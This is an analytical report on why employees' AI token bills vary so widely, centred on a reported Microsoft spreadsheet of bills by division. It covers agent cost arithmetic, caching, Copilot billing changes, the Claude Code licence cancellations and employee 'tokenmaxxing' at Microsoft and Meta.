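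Huang and colleagues estimated that Meta, whose employees had competed for places on a token leaderboard, was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices. Even if the Microsoft sheet had a mean of $1,000, Meta's figure would be nearly four times as high.

Spending limits give a rougher comparison, because many employees spend far less than their limit. Among the more than 50 companies Huang and colleagues spoke with, the lower limits included $250 a month at an aerospace and defence manufacturer and $500 at a pharmaceutical company. Budgets at Workday and Stripe were about $2,000, and Uber set a limit of $1,500 but allowed exceptions. The median respondent in the Microsoft sheet would exceed the aerospace company's limit but stay well within the others.

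A cap also lowers recorded spending. When the aerospace manufacturer introduced its $250 limit, some heavy users reached it in four days. At that rate, they would have used about $1,250 worth of AI in 20 working days, more than the CoreAI median. Low bills at a company with strict caps may therefore reflect the caps rather than how much AI its employees would have chosen to use.

The interviews also have a selection problem. Huang and colleagues found some of their contacts at an industry conference on data and AI, which probably drew few companies with little interest in AI. SemiAnalysis also sells estimates of AI spending to investors and companies. The interviews show how widely budgets vary, but they can't establish what is typical.

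At the travel-technology company, most employees have a monthly budget of $200, but some can receive tens of thousands of dollars depending on their seniority and role. A $28,000 bill could therefore be an approved expense there. That makes it easier to believe that the Microsoft entry was a real bill, but it does not explain why someone in the sales organization would have needed so much AI.

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did, according to The American Bazaar. That computing probably includes training and testing models, which would not normally appear in an employee's bill for AI tools.

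## How AI use becomes a bill of $5 or $28,000

An AI bill is the sum of many small charges, one for each call a tool makes to a model. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions every working day makes about 100 calls in 28 days. Ten agents working all day can make 300,000 calls in that time, and each call usually involves far more text.

### The cost formula

Suppliers set separate prices for three kinds of token:

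- New input is text that the model has not recently processed, such as a question or a file that an agent opens for the first time.
- Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and can reuse at a lower price.
- Output is the text that the model writes. It includes the "thinking" that many models write out before they answer.

One call to a model costs:

(new input tokens × price of new input) + (cached input tokens × price of cached input) + (output tokens × price of output)

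The bill is the total cost of all calls in the 28 days. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used essentially this formula to measure the cost of agents. For Claude models, it added a separate charge for storing text in the cache.

The table gives list prices per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, for two models in use in summer 2026. One is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Microsoft was making its internal default in August, according to IT之家's *消息称微软收紧AI成本，有员工28天挥霍2.8万美元Token* (2026). The other is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

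| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before August 21, 2026 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from August 21, 2026 | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |

The lower Sol prices are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the earlier ones are in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the cut to August 21. That was only a few days before the spreadsheet became news, so most of the AI use it records probably took place at the earlier prices. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* and, for cached input, Anthropic's *Pricing*.

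Both companies charge 25% more for new input that the model stores for reuse, and nearly all of an agent's input is of this kind. If OpenAI's surcharge was the same before the cut, an agent's new input cost $6.25 per million tokens with either model in early August.

Late in a coding task, for example, an agent might send GPT-5.6 Sol 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation from the cache and 2,000 tokens of new test results, and get 1,000 tokens back. At the earlier prices, the call would cost about 9 cents: 5 cents for the cached text, 3 cents for the output and a little over 1 cent for the new text.

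### Why an agent costs more than a chat

A model has no memory of earlier calls, so the tool must resend the whole conversation each time. A chatbot typically does this once for each message a person types, but an agent does it at every step, and one instruction can lead to 50 or 100 steps.

An agent also adds everything it reads to the conversation, which makes it grow quickly. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of software documentation at 25,000 and a research paper PDF at 125,000. If an agent opens the documentation page at step 10 of a 50-step task, it sends the page again with each of the 40 remaining calls, which adds a million tokens to the total input.

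The growth is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of model output and test results. The first call has an input of 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the third 14,000. Over n calls, the total input is:

10,000 × n + 1,000 × n × (n − 1)

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a long task nearly quadruples its total input.

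| Steps | Input on the last call | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 tokens | 190,000 tokens | $1.20 | $0.51 |
| 50 | 108,000 tokens | 2,950,000 tokens | $16.00 | $3.35 |
| 100 | 208,000 tokens | 10,900,000 tokens | $57.00 | $9.15 |

The costs are for Claude Opus 5, with 1,000 tokens of output at each step.

Agents also repeat work. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's most expensive attempts at a task were those in which it most often reopened and re-edited the same files. With the costlier models, around half of all file actions were repeats. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The researchers think one likely reason is that models can't reliably recognize an impossible task and stop.

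Several agents can also work side by side, each with its own conversation. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents in Claude Code uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the agents plan their work before they start.

### What caching saves

In the 100-step task, only 208,000 of the 10.9 million input tokens are new. The rest are repeats, and with caching they cost a tenth of the normal price. This cuts the task's cost by 84%, from $57 to $9.15. Caching saves less on short tasks, 58% on the 10-step one, because they repeat less.

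Even with caching, long conversations are expensive. Two separate 50-step tasks cost $6.70 together, 27% less than one 100-step task, because the second task starts with a short conversation. Anthropic therefore advises programmers to clear the conversation before starting unrelated work, and it lists long sessions that nobody cleared among the usual causes of unexpectedly high spending.

For companies that pay by the token, Claude Code's cache also expires after five minutes by default. The first message after a longer break makes the model process the whole conversation again. If a programmer comes back from lunch to a 200,000-token conversation, the input for the next call costs $1.25 instead of 10 cents.

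An agent that works on a schedule can run up these charges while nobody is using the computer. Suppose someone leaves such a conversation open with a task that repeats every ten minutes. The cache expires between runs, so each run costs at least $1.25. After 28 days the bill would be more than $5,000.

When the input to a GPT-5.6 Sol call exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the entire call. Claude Opus 5 has no such surcharge.

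### Four illustrative bills

The four cases below are hypothetical. Each describes a pattern of use chosen to produce an amount in the spreadsheet, so the close match is not evidence that anyone at Microsoft used AI that way.

All four use list prices and assume 20 working days in the 28-day window. The agent tasks follow the pattern in the table above, with 10,000 tokens at the start, 2,000 more at each step and 1,000 tokens of output per step. Each step takes about 30 seconds. The cache works perfectly unless the description includes a break.

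- Occasional chat: An employee asks GPT-5.6 Sol five questions each working day, or 100 in all. Each has 4,000 tokens of input, including pasted text, and gets 1,000 tokens in reply. There is no caching. At the prices before August 21, the input costs $2 and the output $3, for a bill of $5.
- Daily coding help: A programmer gives an agent three 50-step tasks each working day, or 60 in all. On GPT-5.6 Sol at the same prices, each task costs $3.60, for a total of $216. The programmer also asks 25 questions a day like those in the chat case, which adds $25. The bill is $241, the same as Azure's median.
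- Steady agent use: A programmer gives Claude Opus 5 five 100-step tasks each working day, or 100 in all, at $9.15 each. Halfway through each task the programmer spends more than five minutes checking the work, and the expired cache adds 62 cents. The bill is $977, close to CoreAI's median of $975.
- Many agents: Ten agents using Claude Opus 5 each complete one 100-step task an hour. They run 11 hours a day on all 28 days and complete 3,080 tasks. The bill is about $28,200, close to the spreadsheet's highest entry.

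The next table shows what the same use would cost at each set of prices.

| Case | Total tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol, before August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, from August 21 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional chat | 500,000 | $5.00 | $3.60 | $4.50 |
| Daily coding help | 183 million | $241 | $179 | $223 |
| Steady agent use | 1.1 billion | $1,027 | $781 | $977 |
| Many agents | 34 billion | $29,700 | $22,500 | $28,200 |

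OpenAI's price cut lowers these bills by about a quarter, but the choice of model can change them much more. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, costs a fifth as much as Opus 5 for every kind of token, so steady agent use would cost $195 if Haiku could do the work in the same number of tokens. Opus 5's "fast mode" costs twice the normal price, which would bring the bill to about $1,950.

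The length of the conversations also affects the bill. If the agents in the largest case worked for 400 steps before starting afresh, each task would cost about $96. Five agents working ten hours a day, on working days only, would then cost about $28,900. They would run for 1,000 hours in total, compared with 3,080 for the ten agents.

Some outside figures suggest that the cases are realistic in scale. Daily coding help costs $12 per working day, close to Anthropic's average of about $13 per developer for each day of Claude Code use. The largest case uses 34 billion tokens, about an eighth of what Huang and colleagues reported for Meta's heaviest user over 30 days. They also reported that Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens.

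### How much token use varies

Bai and colleagues measured how token use varied across 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. An agent attempted each task four times with each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without human help. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

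The most expensive task took about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest, averaged over models and runs. When the same model repeated the same task, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off.

An employee who hands a task to an agent also can't know precisely what it will cost. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the group expected to take over an hour. Models' advance estimates of their own token use were inaccurate and consistently too low.

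Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, used fewer tasks and more repeats. Smékal wrote 12 descriptions of each of five tasks from the same collection and ran every description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking, for a total of 2,700 runs. All of them used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Repeated runs with the same description and settings typically varied in cost by a factor of 1.34. If a task usually costs $1, about two-thirds of runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34. The most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found.

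Users' choices had larger effects. Raising the level of thinking from low to maximum increased the average cost per run from about 12 cents to 56 cents. Shortening a full description to a brief account of what the user needs increased the cost by about 30% overall, with increases of 13% on one task and 115% on another. Two engineers with the same assignment could therefore get quite different bills, depending on how they wrote their instructions and set up the tool.

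Random variation between runs matters much less over a whole month, because high and low costs mostly cancel out. In the daily coding case, if each of the 60 tasks varied as much as in Smékal's experiment, chance would typically change their total cost by only about 4%. A very rare run that used 30 times the normal amount would matter more, but this kind of luck can't plausibly explain why CoreAI's median is four times Azure's. Differences in the number of tasks, their length and the choice of model are more likely explanations.

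The studies differ on which type of token makes up the largest share of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest cost at every stage of the work. In the Kimi K3 runs, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Both results can be right because the shares depend on the model's prices and the length of the task. In the worked example on Claude Opus 5, cached input makes up 42% of the cost of a 50-step task and 58% of the cost of a 100-step one.

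All these tasks were repairs to public software. Work at Microsoft may involve larger programs and more interruptions, so the studies are a better guide to how costs vary than to what an employee's task would cost.

### GitHub Copilot's AI Credits

GitHub changed how it charges for Copilot for the same reasons. Until June 2026, Copilot customers drew on an allowance of "premium requests". GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost a user the same amount. The company absorbed much of the rising cost and called the arrangement "no longer sustainable".

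On June 1, GitHub replaced the requests with AI Credits. (ITPro dated the change to April, when GitHub announced it.) Copilot now converts new input, cached input and output into credits at each model's published prices. Suggestions that complete a line of code as a programmer types still cost nothing extra.

Subscription prices stayed the same, at $19 per user per month for Copilot Business and $39 for Copilot Enterprise, and each plan includes credits equal to its price. For June, July and August, GitHub raised the included credits for existing customers to $30 for Business and $70 for Enterprise. A company's employees share their credits, so light users leave more for heavy ones. When the credits run out, the company can pay for more at the published prices or stop further use.

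An agent can use up these amounts quickly, as in the worked cases. The $19 in a Business plan covers two of the 100-step tasks on Claude Opus 5. The programmer in the daily coding case would use up even the temporary $70 Enterprise allowance on the sixth working day, and a $28,000 bill equals 400 of those allowances. On the day the change took effect, some customers said they had used a month's credits in less than a day, according to Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026).

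It is not clear whether Microsoft charges its own divisions for Copilot in credits. But under the new system, GitHub can convert an individual's tokens into dollars at list prices, and Microsoft's internal tool may do the same. Claude Code displays a similar dollar figure, which ignores temporary price cuts and negotiated discounts.

### Why bills rose while the price per token fell

Some token prices have fallen sharply. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1. In late 2025, it cut those prices by two-thirds, to $5 and $25, for the next version, Claude Opus 4.5 (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*). OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80% on July 30, 2026.

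Over the same period, the average Claude Code bill went up. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 per developer per day and about $50 to $60 per month. By August 2026, the averages were about $13 per day of use and $150 to $250 per month. The monthly figure rose faster than the daily one, which suggests developers were using the tool on more days, perhaps 15 a month instead of nine. The two sets of figures may cover different kinds of customers, so the comparison is rough.

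Part of the increase probably comes from developers moving to better models. The 2025 monthly average was for Claude Sonnet 4, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4 to Opus 5 would have paid two-thirds more per token, even though Opus had become much cheaper.

OpenAI's main models became more expensive for most of this period. GPT-5 cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output when Bai and colleagues ran their experiments. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15, and GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. Even after the August cut, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than three times as much as GPT-5 for input and twice as much for output. The price of a given level of ability may well have fallen throughout, but employees who always chose the newest model would not have seen their costs fall.

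The shift from chat to agents is the other part of the explanation. In the worked cases, the ten agents use nearly 70,000 times as many tokens as occasional chat. Their average price is lower, at 83 cents per million tokens compared with $10, because most of their tokens are cached input, but their bill is still more than 5,000 times as high.

Forecasters expect both trends to continue. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that agents could increase token use 24-fold by 2030. The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by nearly 90% between 2025 and 2030. If both forecasts are right and customers get the full saving, total spending would still be about 2.4 times as high. Gartner expects suppliers to keep some of the saving, which would push the total higher.

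## Differences in jobs and in access to tools

Most large AI bills probably come from agents, so a division's median depends largely on how many of its people run agents and for how long. Engineers may run agents more than salespeople because their work suits it. Some divisions may also have had access to agents that others lacked. Salespeople may use more AI than their bills show, through products that Microsoft's internal tool doesn't count.

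### The argument from jobs

If differences in jobs explain the gaps between the medians, four things should be true:

1. Coding agents use more tokens than other AI tools.
2. Engineers use coding agents more than sales and office staff do.
3. Some divisions have a larger share of engineers than others.
4. The difference in the share of engineers is big enough to produce the gaps.

There is strong evidence, including the experiments on the cost of agents, that coding agents use the most tokens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) draws on about two quadrillion tokens of paid use at OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models. Agent and coding requests there tended to use more tokens than others. Huang and colleagues estimate that coding accounts for over 70% of the combined recurring revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

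OpenAI's staff provide the clearest comparison between occupations. By January 2026, its engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, the company's coding agent, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). In legal and recruiting, the share was close to zero. Huang and colleagues found a similar divide at the large companies they interviewed, where most of the larger AI spending was in engineering and data science.

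In ordinary chat, engineers stand out much less. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations, each studied six months after it adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. At the average organization, engineers and technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives 9%, and sales and account managers 4%. These shares don't show which occupations are more likely to use ChatGPT, because the researchers didn't know how many people each organization employed in each job. Analysts and marketing staff who used it sent more messages than the average user at their company.

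The gap between jobs in the use of agents may be closing. By April 2026, Codex was the dominant AI tool in all of OpenAI's job functions, including those that had barely used it in January. But OpenAI makes Codex, so its salespeople may be well ahead of those at other companies. The figures are also shares of each group's AI use, so a recruiter could do most of her AI work in Codex and still use far fewer tokens than an engineer.

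There is no public count of engineers in each Microsoft division. Customer and Partner Solutions very likely has the smallest share of engineers because it is a sales organization. It is much less clear how the other six divisions compare.

### How much the mix of jobs could explain

The last column shows the share of agent users that would produce each division's median. The calculation assumes that regular users of coding agents had a median bill of $975, as in CoreAI, and that everyone else had a median of $50. It also assumes that bills in both groups followed the lognormal pattern and varied as much as those in the whole sheet seem to.

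| Division | Median AI bill | Share of agent users needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | 100% |
| Security | $526 | 74% |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | 71% |
| Cloud + AI | $325 | 60% |
| Experiences + Devices | $250 | 53% |
| Azure | $241 | 52% |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | 37% |

The $50 figure is a guess, and it matters most for the divisions at the bottom of the table. Customer and Partner Solutions would need only 16% agent users if everyone else had a median of $100, which seems realistic for a sales organization with some technical staff. The mix of jobs can therefore explain a large gap in spending between sales and engineering.

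This explanation fits the gap between CoreAI and Azure less well. It would require that about 40% to 60% of the people who reported a bill under Azure are not regular agent users, even though the group builds and runs a cloud service. That range holds whether those people's median bill is $10 or $100.

### Azure's low median

Azure's respondents may not all have been engineers, but even engineers differ greatly in how much they use AI tools. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) started with 584 engineers who had worked on one of the main products of JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, 178 of them, or 30%, had no recorded use of coding agents. These engineers had previously made slightly more changes to the code than the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

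Microsoft engineers who used no AI probably left the column blank, so they would not lower Azure's median. Light users would lower it, and JetBrains had many of those too. Among the JetBrains engineers with recorded use, the one at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as the one at the 10th. Under the lognormal pattern, the same ratio in the Microsoft sheet would be about 52. So engineers working on one product at one company differed at least as much as Microsoft's respondents, who included salespeople.

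Agarwal and colleagues found that the number and size of engineers' code changes, together with their role, team, bug-tracker activity and earlier work, explained 38% of the variation in token use between engineers. Even in weeks with similar numbers of code changes, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. In a separate company survey, 89% of technical staff's evaluations covered the use of agents for something besides writing code, such as research or planning.

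Someone who keeps Azure's servers running may have less use for a coding agent than someone who writes new software in CoreAI. But two people doing the same work can use AI tools very differently, so job title is a poor predictor of how much an engineer spends on them.

AI tool use seems to spread among colleagues. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. They looked at who started using GitHub Copilot CLI, an agent that programmers operate by typing instructions in a text window. The strongest predictor of adoption was use by other people under the same manager's manager. When more than a quarter of that group had used the tool in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as when nobody had.

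The amount of code an engineer produced had a smaller effect. Engineers who had created two or more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a week had 34% higher odds of trying the tool than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it.

Agent use clusters in parts of the organization, though the researchers couldn't tell whether colleagues influenced each other or similar people worked together. Because of this clustering, CoreAI, which builds coding agents, could have a higher median than Azure even if the two employed the same mix of engineers.

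### The lowest median and the highest bill

Customer and Partner Solutions had both the lowest median and the $28,000 bill. One hypothesis is that most of its respondents didn't code, while a minority built software for customers and used agents as heavily as engineers elsewhere.

Microsoft has jobs of that kind. A pay table in ITC.ua's *How much do AI specialists earn at Microsoft* lists cloud solution architecture at $130,000 to $207,285 a year and customer experience engineering at $126,422 to $239,585. Cloud solution architects generally help customers design systems on a cloud service and may build working prototypes. Customer experience engineers typically help customers get a product running and solve technical problems. The table doesn't give the division for either job, but software companies commonly employ such people in their sales organizations.

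The two-group calculation also makes it more likely that the employee was a technical user. About one in 70 people would have a bill of $28,000 or more in a group with a median bill of $975, compared with about one in 50,000 in a group with a median of $50. Extreme bills may be more common in reality than in a lognormal distribution, but if the entry is correct, the employee almost certainly used AI very differently from most of the division.

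The employee was not necessarily an engineer. Bain's *How Token Economics Will Change Opex* lists "sales rainmakers" and strategy directors alongside senior engineers among the people who now say they don't need a team. Bain also reports that the top 5% of users in a company often consume more tokens than everyone else combined. Gergely reported that some vice presidents were among the 20 heaviest token users on Microsoft's internal ranking, even though they rarely wrote code.

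A technical mistake could also have produced the bill. A founder of a software infrastructure company told Gergely that one person there had spent about $10,000 in a week after setting up caching incorrectly. At that rate, the bill would reach $28,000 in less than three weeks. The hypothesis about technical staff fits both the low median and the high bill, but it cannot be confirmed without the employee's job title.

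### Which tools each division had

Limited access to AI tools can keep spending low in any job. Huang and colleagues found that employees at many financial companies could use only the AI tools that came with Microsoft's platform, so their employers had little cost to worry about.

Microsoft's engineers had much more choice. They had used GitHub Copilot in their code editors for several years, and in early 2026 the company also approved two command-line agents, Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Any engineer could use Copilot CLI, but only certain divisions and individuals could use Claude Code, and the list changed over time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention two large divisions with broad access but don't name them.

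The divisions with early access to Claude Code were probably CoreAI and Experiences + Devices. LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* reported in February 2026, citing The Verge, that CoreAI had been testing the tool for several months and that Microsoft had now asked engineers in Experiences + Devices to install it. CoreAI's median spending on AI tools was almost four times that of Experiences + Devices. Early access can't explain that difference if both divisions had it, unless CoreAI had it for longer.

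Access to a new model can change spending quickly. One introduced at JetBrains in July accounted for 45% of all the engineers' token use within two weeks. If CoreAI's engineers often received models or tools before others, the effect could appear even in a single 28-day window. There is no public evidence that they had such early access in August, or that access differed between Security, Microsoft AI and Azure.

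### The Claude Code cancellations

In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*. The company encouraged project managers and designers, as well as developers, to experiment with coding, and the tool quickly became popular, Angelo wrote. Around the same time, GitHub was developing Copilot CLI, which it released to the general public on February 25, 2026.

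In May, The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its Claude Code licences. Staff in Experiences + Devices had until the end of June to move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe an internal announcement, made soon after April 29, that most engineers would lose their licences in about a month. Microsoft kept its wider partnership with Anthropic, which included an investment of up to $5 billion and the sale of Claude models to Microsoft's cloud customers.

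Microsoft officially said it wanted to consolidate on one tool. The Decoder also reports, citing sources, that savings at the end of the fiscal year were a major reason. The deadline fits that account because Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, although a company might also choose that date for an ordinary software change. Microsoft gave Angelo no comment.

Microsoft also had its own product, Copilot CLI, to protect. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* quotes Warren's observation that Claude Code had "undermined" Copilot CLI, which was less popular among Microsoft's developers and still lacked some of Claude Code's features. Moving thousands of engineers to Copilot CLI would give GitHub more users to learn from, and Microsoft would no longer be promoting a competitor inside the company.

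Copilot CLI may also have worked well at Microsoft. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers completed 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code users. But the two groups may have used the tools for different tasks, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. The researchers published the comparison in July, after the cancellations, and nothing suggests that Microsoft based its decision on it.

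Microsoft's desire to cut costs is hard to separate from its desire to promote its own product, because switching from Claude Code to Copilot serves both. In October 2026, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* reported that Microsoft was still trying to reduce its employees' use of Claude. According to Kanchwala's summary of that report, *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, Microsoft had cut a planned $1 billion in annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third. Saving more than $300 million a year is a convincing motive, but not necessarily the only one.

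The cancellations could have lowered the $250 median for Experiences + Devices, since an AI bill entered in August covers 28 days in July and August, after the division's deadline. However, there is no median from before June to compare it with, and engineers who lost Claude Code may still have had access to Claude. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclosed that they had used GitHub Copilot for their paper, mainly with Claude Opus models. If others could do the same, an engineer who switched tools might have kept using the same model at the same price per token.

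The choice of tool can still affect the bill, because tools differ in how much text they send to the model. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which the cost of building a software feature varied about 2.5-fold between tools that used the same model. The gap between CoreAI and Azure is fourfold, so differences in access to tools would probably have to combine with different models or heavier use to produce it.

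### Chat that the tool may not count

Salespeople may look like lighter users than they are because of how Microsoft charges for chat. Huang and colleagues found that companies with a Microsoft 365 Enterprise subscription can use the standard Copilot chatbot without limit, and that this use doesn't count toward their employees' token budgets. Some employees therefore draft ideas in Copilot before turning to a metered tool. At JetBrains, the system that recorded the use of coding agents did not record the use of chatbots.

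Microsoft's tool may have the same gap, and chat is useful outside engineering. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) compared what people did in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the activities that make up different occupations. Their use of Copilot was relevant to information work generally, but it matched computer and mathematical jobs best and physical jobs much less well. This measures how well the use matches each job, not how much people in the job use Copilot.

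Other companies' spending also varies with how they pay. Ramp found, according to TechInformed, that the median business billed by usage spends about 11 times as much a year on AI built into other products as one that pays only by seat. Heavier users may prefer usage billing, or usage billing may allow businesses to spend more, so the ratio doesn't measure how much AI use per-seat spending leaves out.

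Employees would have to use uncounted chat very heavily for it to explain the gaps in dollars. At early August prices, a short question to GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 5 cents, as in the occasional chat case. Raising the median for Customer and Partner Solutions from $134 to Azure's $241 would take another 2,140 questions per person over 28 days, or 107 per working day.

Long documents could close the gap faster. A question about a 125,000-token research paper would cost about 66 cents without caching, so eight a day would be enough. Some employees may work that way, but the division's median would rise that far only if most of them did. Engineers use chat too, and counting it would raise the other medians. The tool may therefore miss much of what salespeople do with AI, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in cost.

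### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful figures would be AI bills by job title within a single division. They would show whether cloud solution architects in Customer and Partner Solutions spend about as much as engineers, and whether Azure's low median comes from its engineers or from other staff. The table lists a test for each explanation.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
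|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Bills by job title in every division | Engineers in CoreAI and Azure have similar bills, while engineers and salespeople in the same division do not |
| Access | The same engineers' bills before and after June 30, 2026, with the tools and models they used | Bills fall for people who lost Claude Code but not for people who kept it |
| Measurement | A list of the products the tool counts, plus each person's use of the others | Salespeople's bills come much closer to engineers' when all use is priced the same way |

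The access test would also need to allow for the cheaper default model that Microsoft introduced in August.

The spreadsheet is too small for most of these comparisons. Dividing 350 bills among seven divisions and only two kinds of job would leave an average of 25 per group, enough to detect only differences of about threefold or more. Microsoft has far better records. Murphy-Hill and colleagues linked logs of tool use to personnel data, including each engineer's division and career stage. If Microsoft added token costs to such data, it could compare engineers in Azure and CoreAI directly.

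## Incentives, budgets and rewards

Microsoft spent years encouraging its staff to use AI, and in July 2026 it began setting budgets for its use. Both policies could have affected the AI bills in the spreadsheet. One engineer may need an agent to finish a task, while another with the same job and tools uses one to raise a number on a company dashboard.

### Tokenmaxxing and heavy use

Tokenmaxxing means using tokens that the work doesn't need, so the size of a bill doesn't show whether someone is doing it. An engineer who runs ten agents for a month to rewrite an old program could have a $28,000 bill without tokenmaxxing. Someone who has an agent build a feature they plan to delete is tokenmaxxing, even if the bill is only $100.

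A lack of finished code doesn't prove that engineers inflated their AI use. JetBrains set no target for AI spending, so its engineers had little reason to inflate theirs. Yet Agarwal and colleagues reported that in 59% of their survey answers about coding agents, these engineers described some of the value as experiments and learning with no tangible benefit so far. An engineer may learn from a discarded prototype that an idea won't work.

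The surest way to tell the difference is to ask employees what they are doing. Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at the e-commerce company Shopify, told Gergely about checking in with the highest spenders for this reason. Shopify also cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. This has caught "runaway agents" that run up large, unintended bills.

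### Evidence of tokenmaxxing at Microsoft

The most detailed evidence comes from one anonymous Microsoft engineer, whom Gergely interviewed for an article in April 2026. The engineer asked AI questions already answered in the internal documentation, had it prototype features that nobody planned to build, and used an agent even for work that would have been faster to do by hand.

Internal dashboards at Microsoft tracked token use and the percentage of code that AI had written. One fairly new engineer, worried about job security, didn't want to appear to use too little AI but wasn't trying to top the token leaderboard.

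*'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025), citing Business Insider, reports that Julia Liuson, the president of Microsoft's Developer Division, emailed managers in June 2025 telling them to include the use of internal AI tools in performance reviews. The Developer Division had been part of CoreAI since that January, so the pressure to use AI tools may have been especially strong in CoreAI, which later had the highest median of any division.

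Ynetnews also described tokenmaxxing at Microsoft, but it relied on other reports. Parikh's warning in August suggests that management took the problem seriously. There is no public estimate of how many employees were tokenmaxxing, or in which divisions.

The worked examples of agent costs allow a rough estimate of how much tokenmaxxing could add to a bill. A throwaway prototype that takes 100 steps costs about $9.15 on Claude Opus 5, so building one every working day would add about $183 over 28 days. That is more than half the overall median of $300, but only about a quarter of the $734 gap between the medians of CoreAI and Azure. Tokenmaxxing would have to be both intense and common in CoreAI to explain most of that gap.

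### The Meta leaderboard

The best-documented case is at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the leaderboard tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and a new review system offered its best performers much larger bonuses.

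Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times that average. Munis estimated that this use cost more than $1.4 million, based on a price of $5 per million tokens. If the tokens were mostly cached input, as in the worked case with ten agents, the average price would be 83 cents per million and the cost would be about $233,000.

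Some of this use was for show. Meta engineers told Gergely that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which colleagues could check because the prompts were visible. One engineer linked some service failures to careless AI-written code. Another suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model, but offered no evidence.

The leaderboard came down within two days of the first press report in April. Gergely wrote that Meta had abolished it, but Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without the company asking.

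Token use can be high without a contest of this kind, although contests are common at the companies with the highest figures. OpenAI also has an employee leaderboard, and its heaviest user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March, three-quarters of what Meta's top user used in a month. Neither total measures how much of the work was useful.

### How common tokenmaxxing is

Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Huang and colleagues, who spoke with more than 50 of SemiAnalysis's customers, said the stories from Meta and Uber give an exaggerated picture of companies in general. They blamed poor incentives and lax oversight at such companies, and said they didn't find the same problems elsewhere. At many of the organizations they spoke with, most employees spent far less than their limits.

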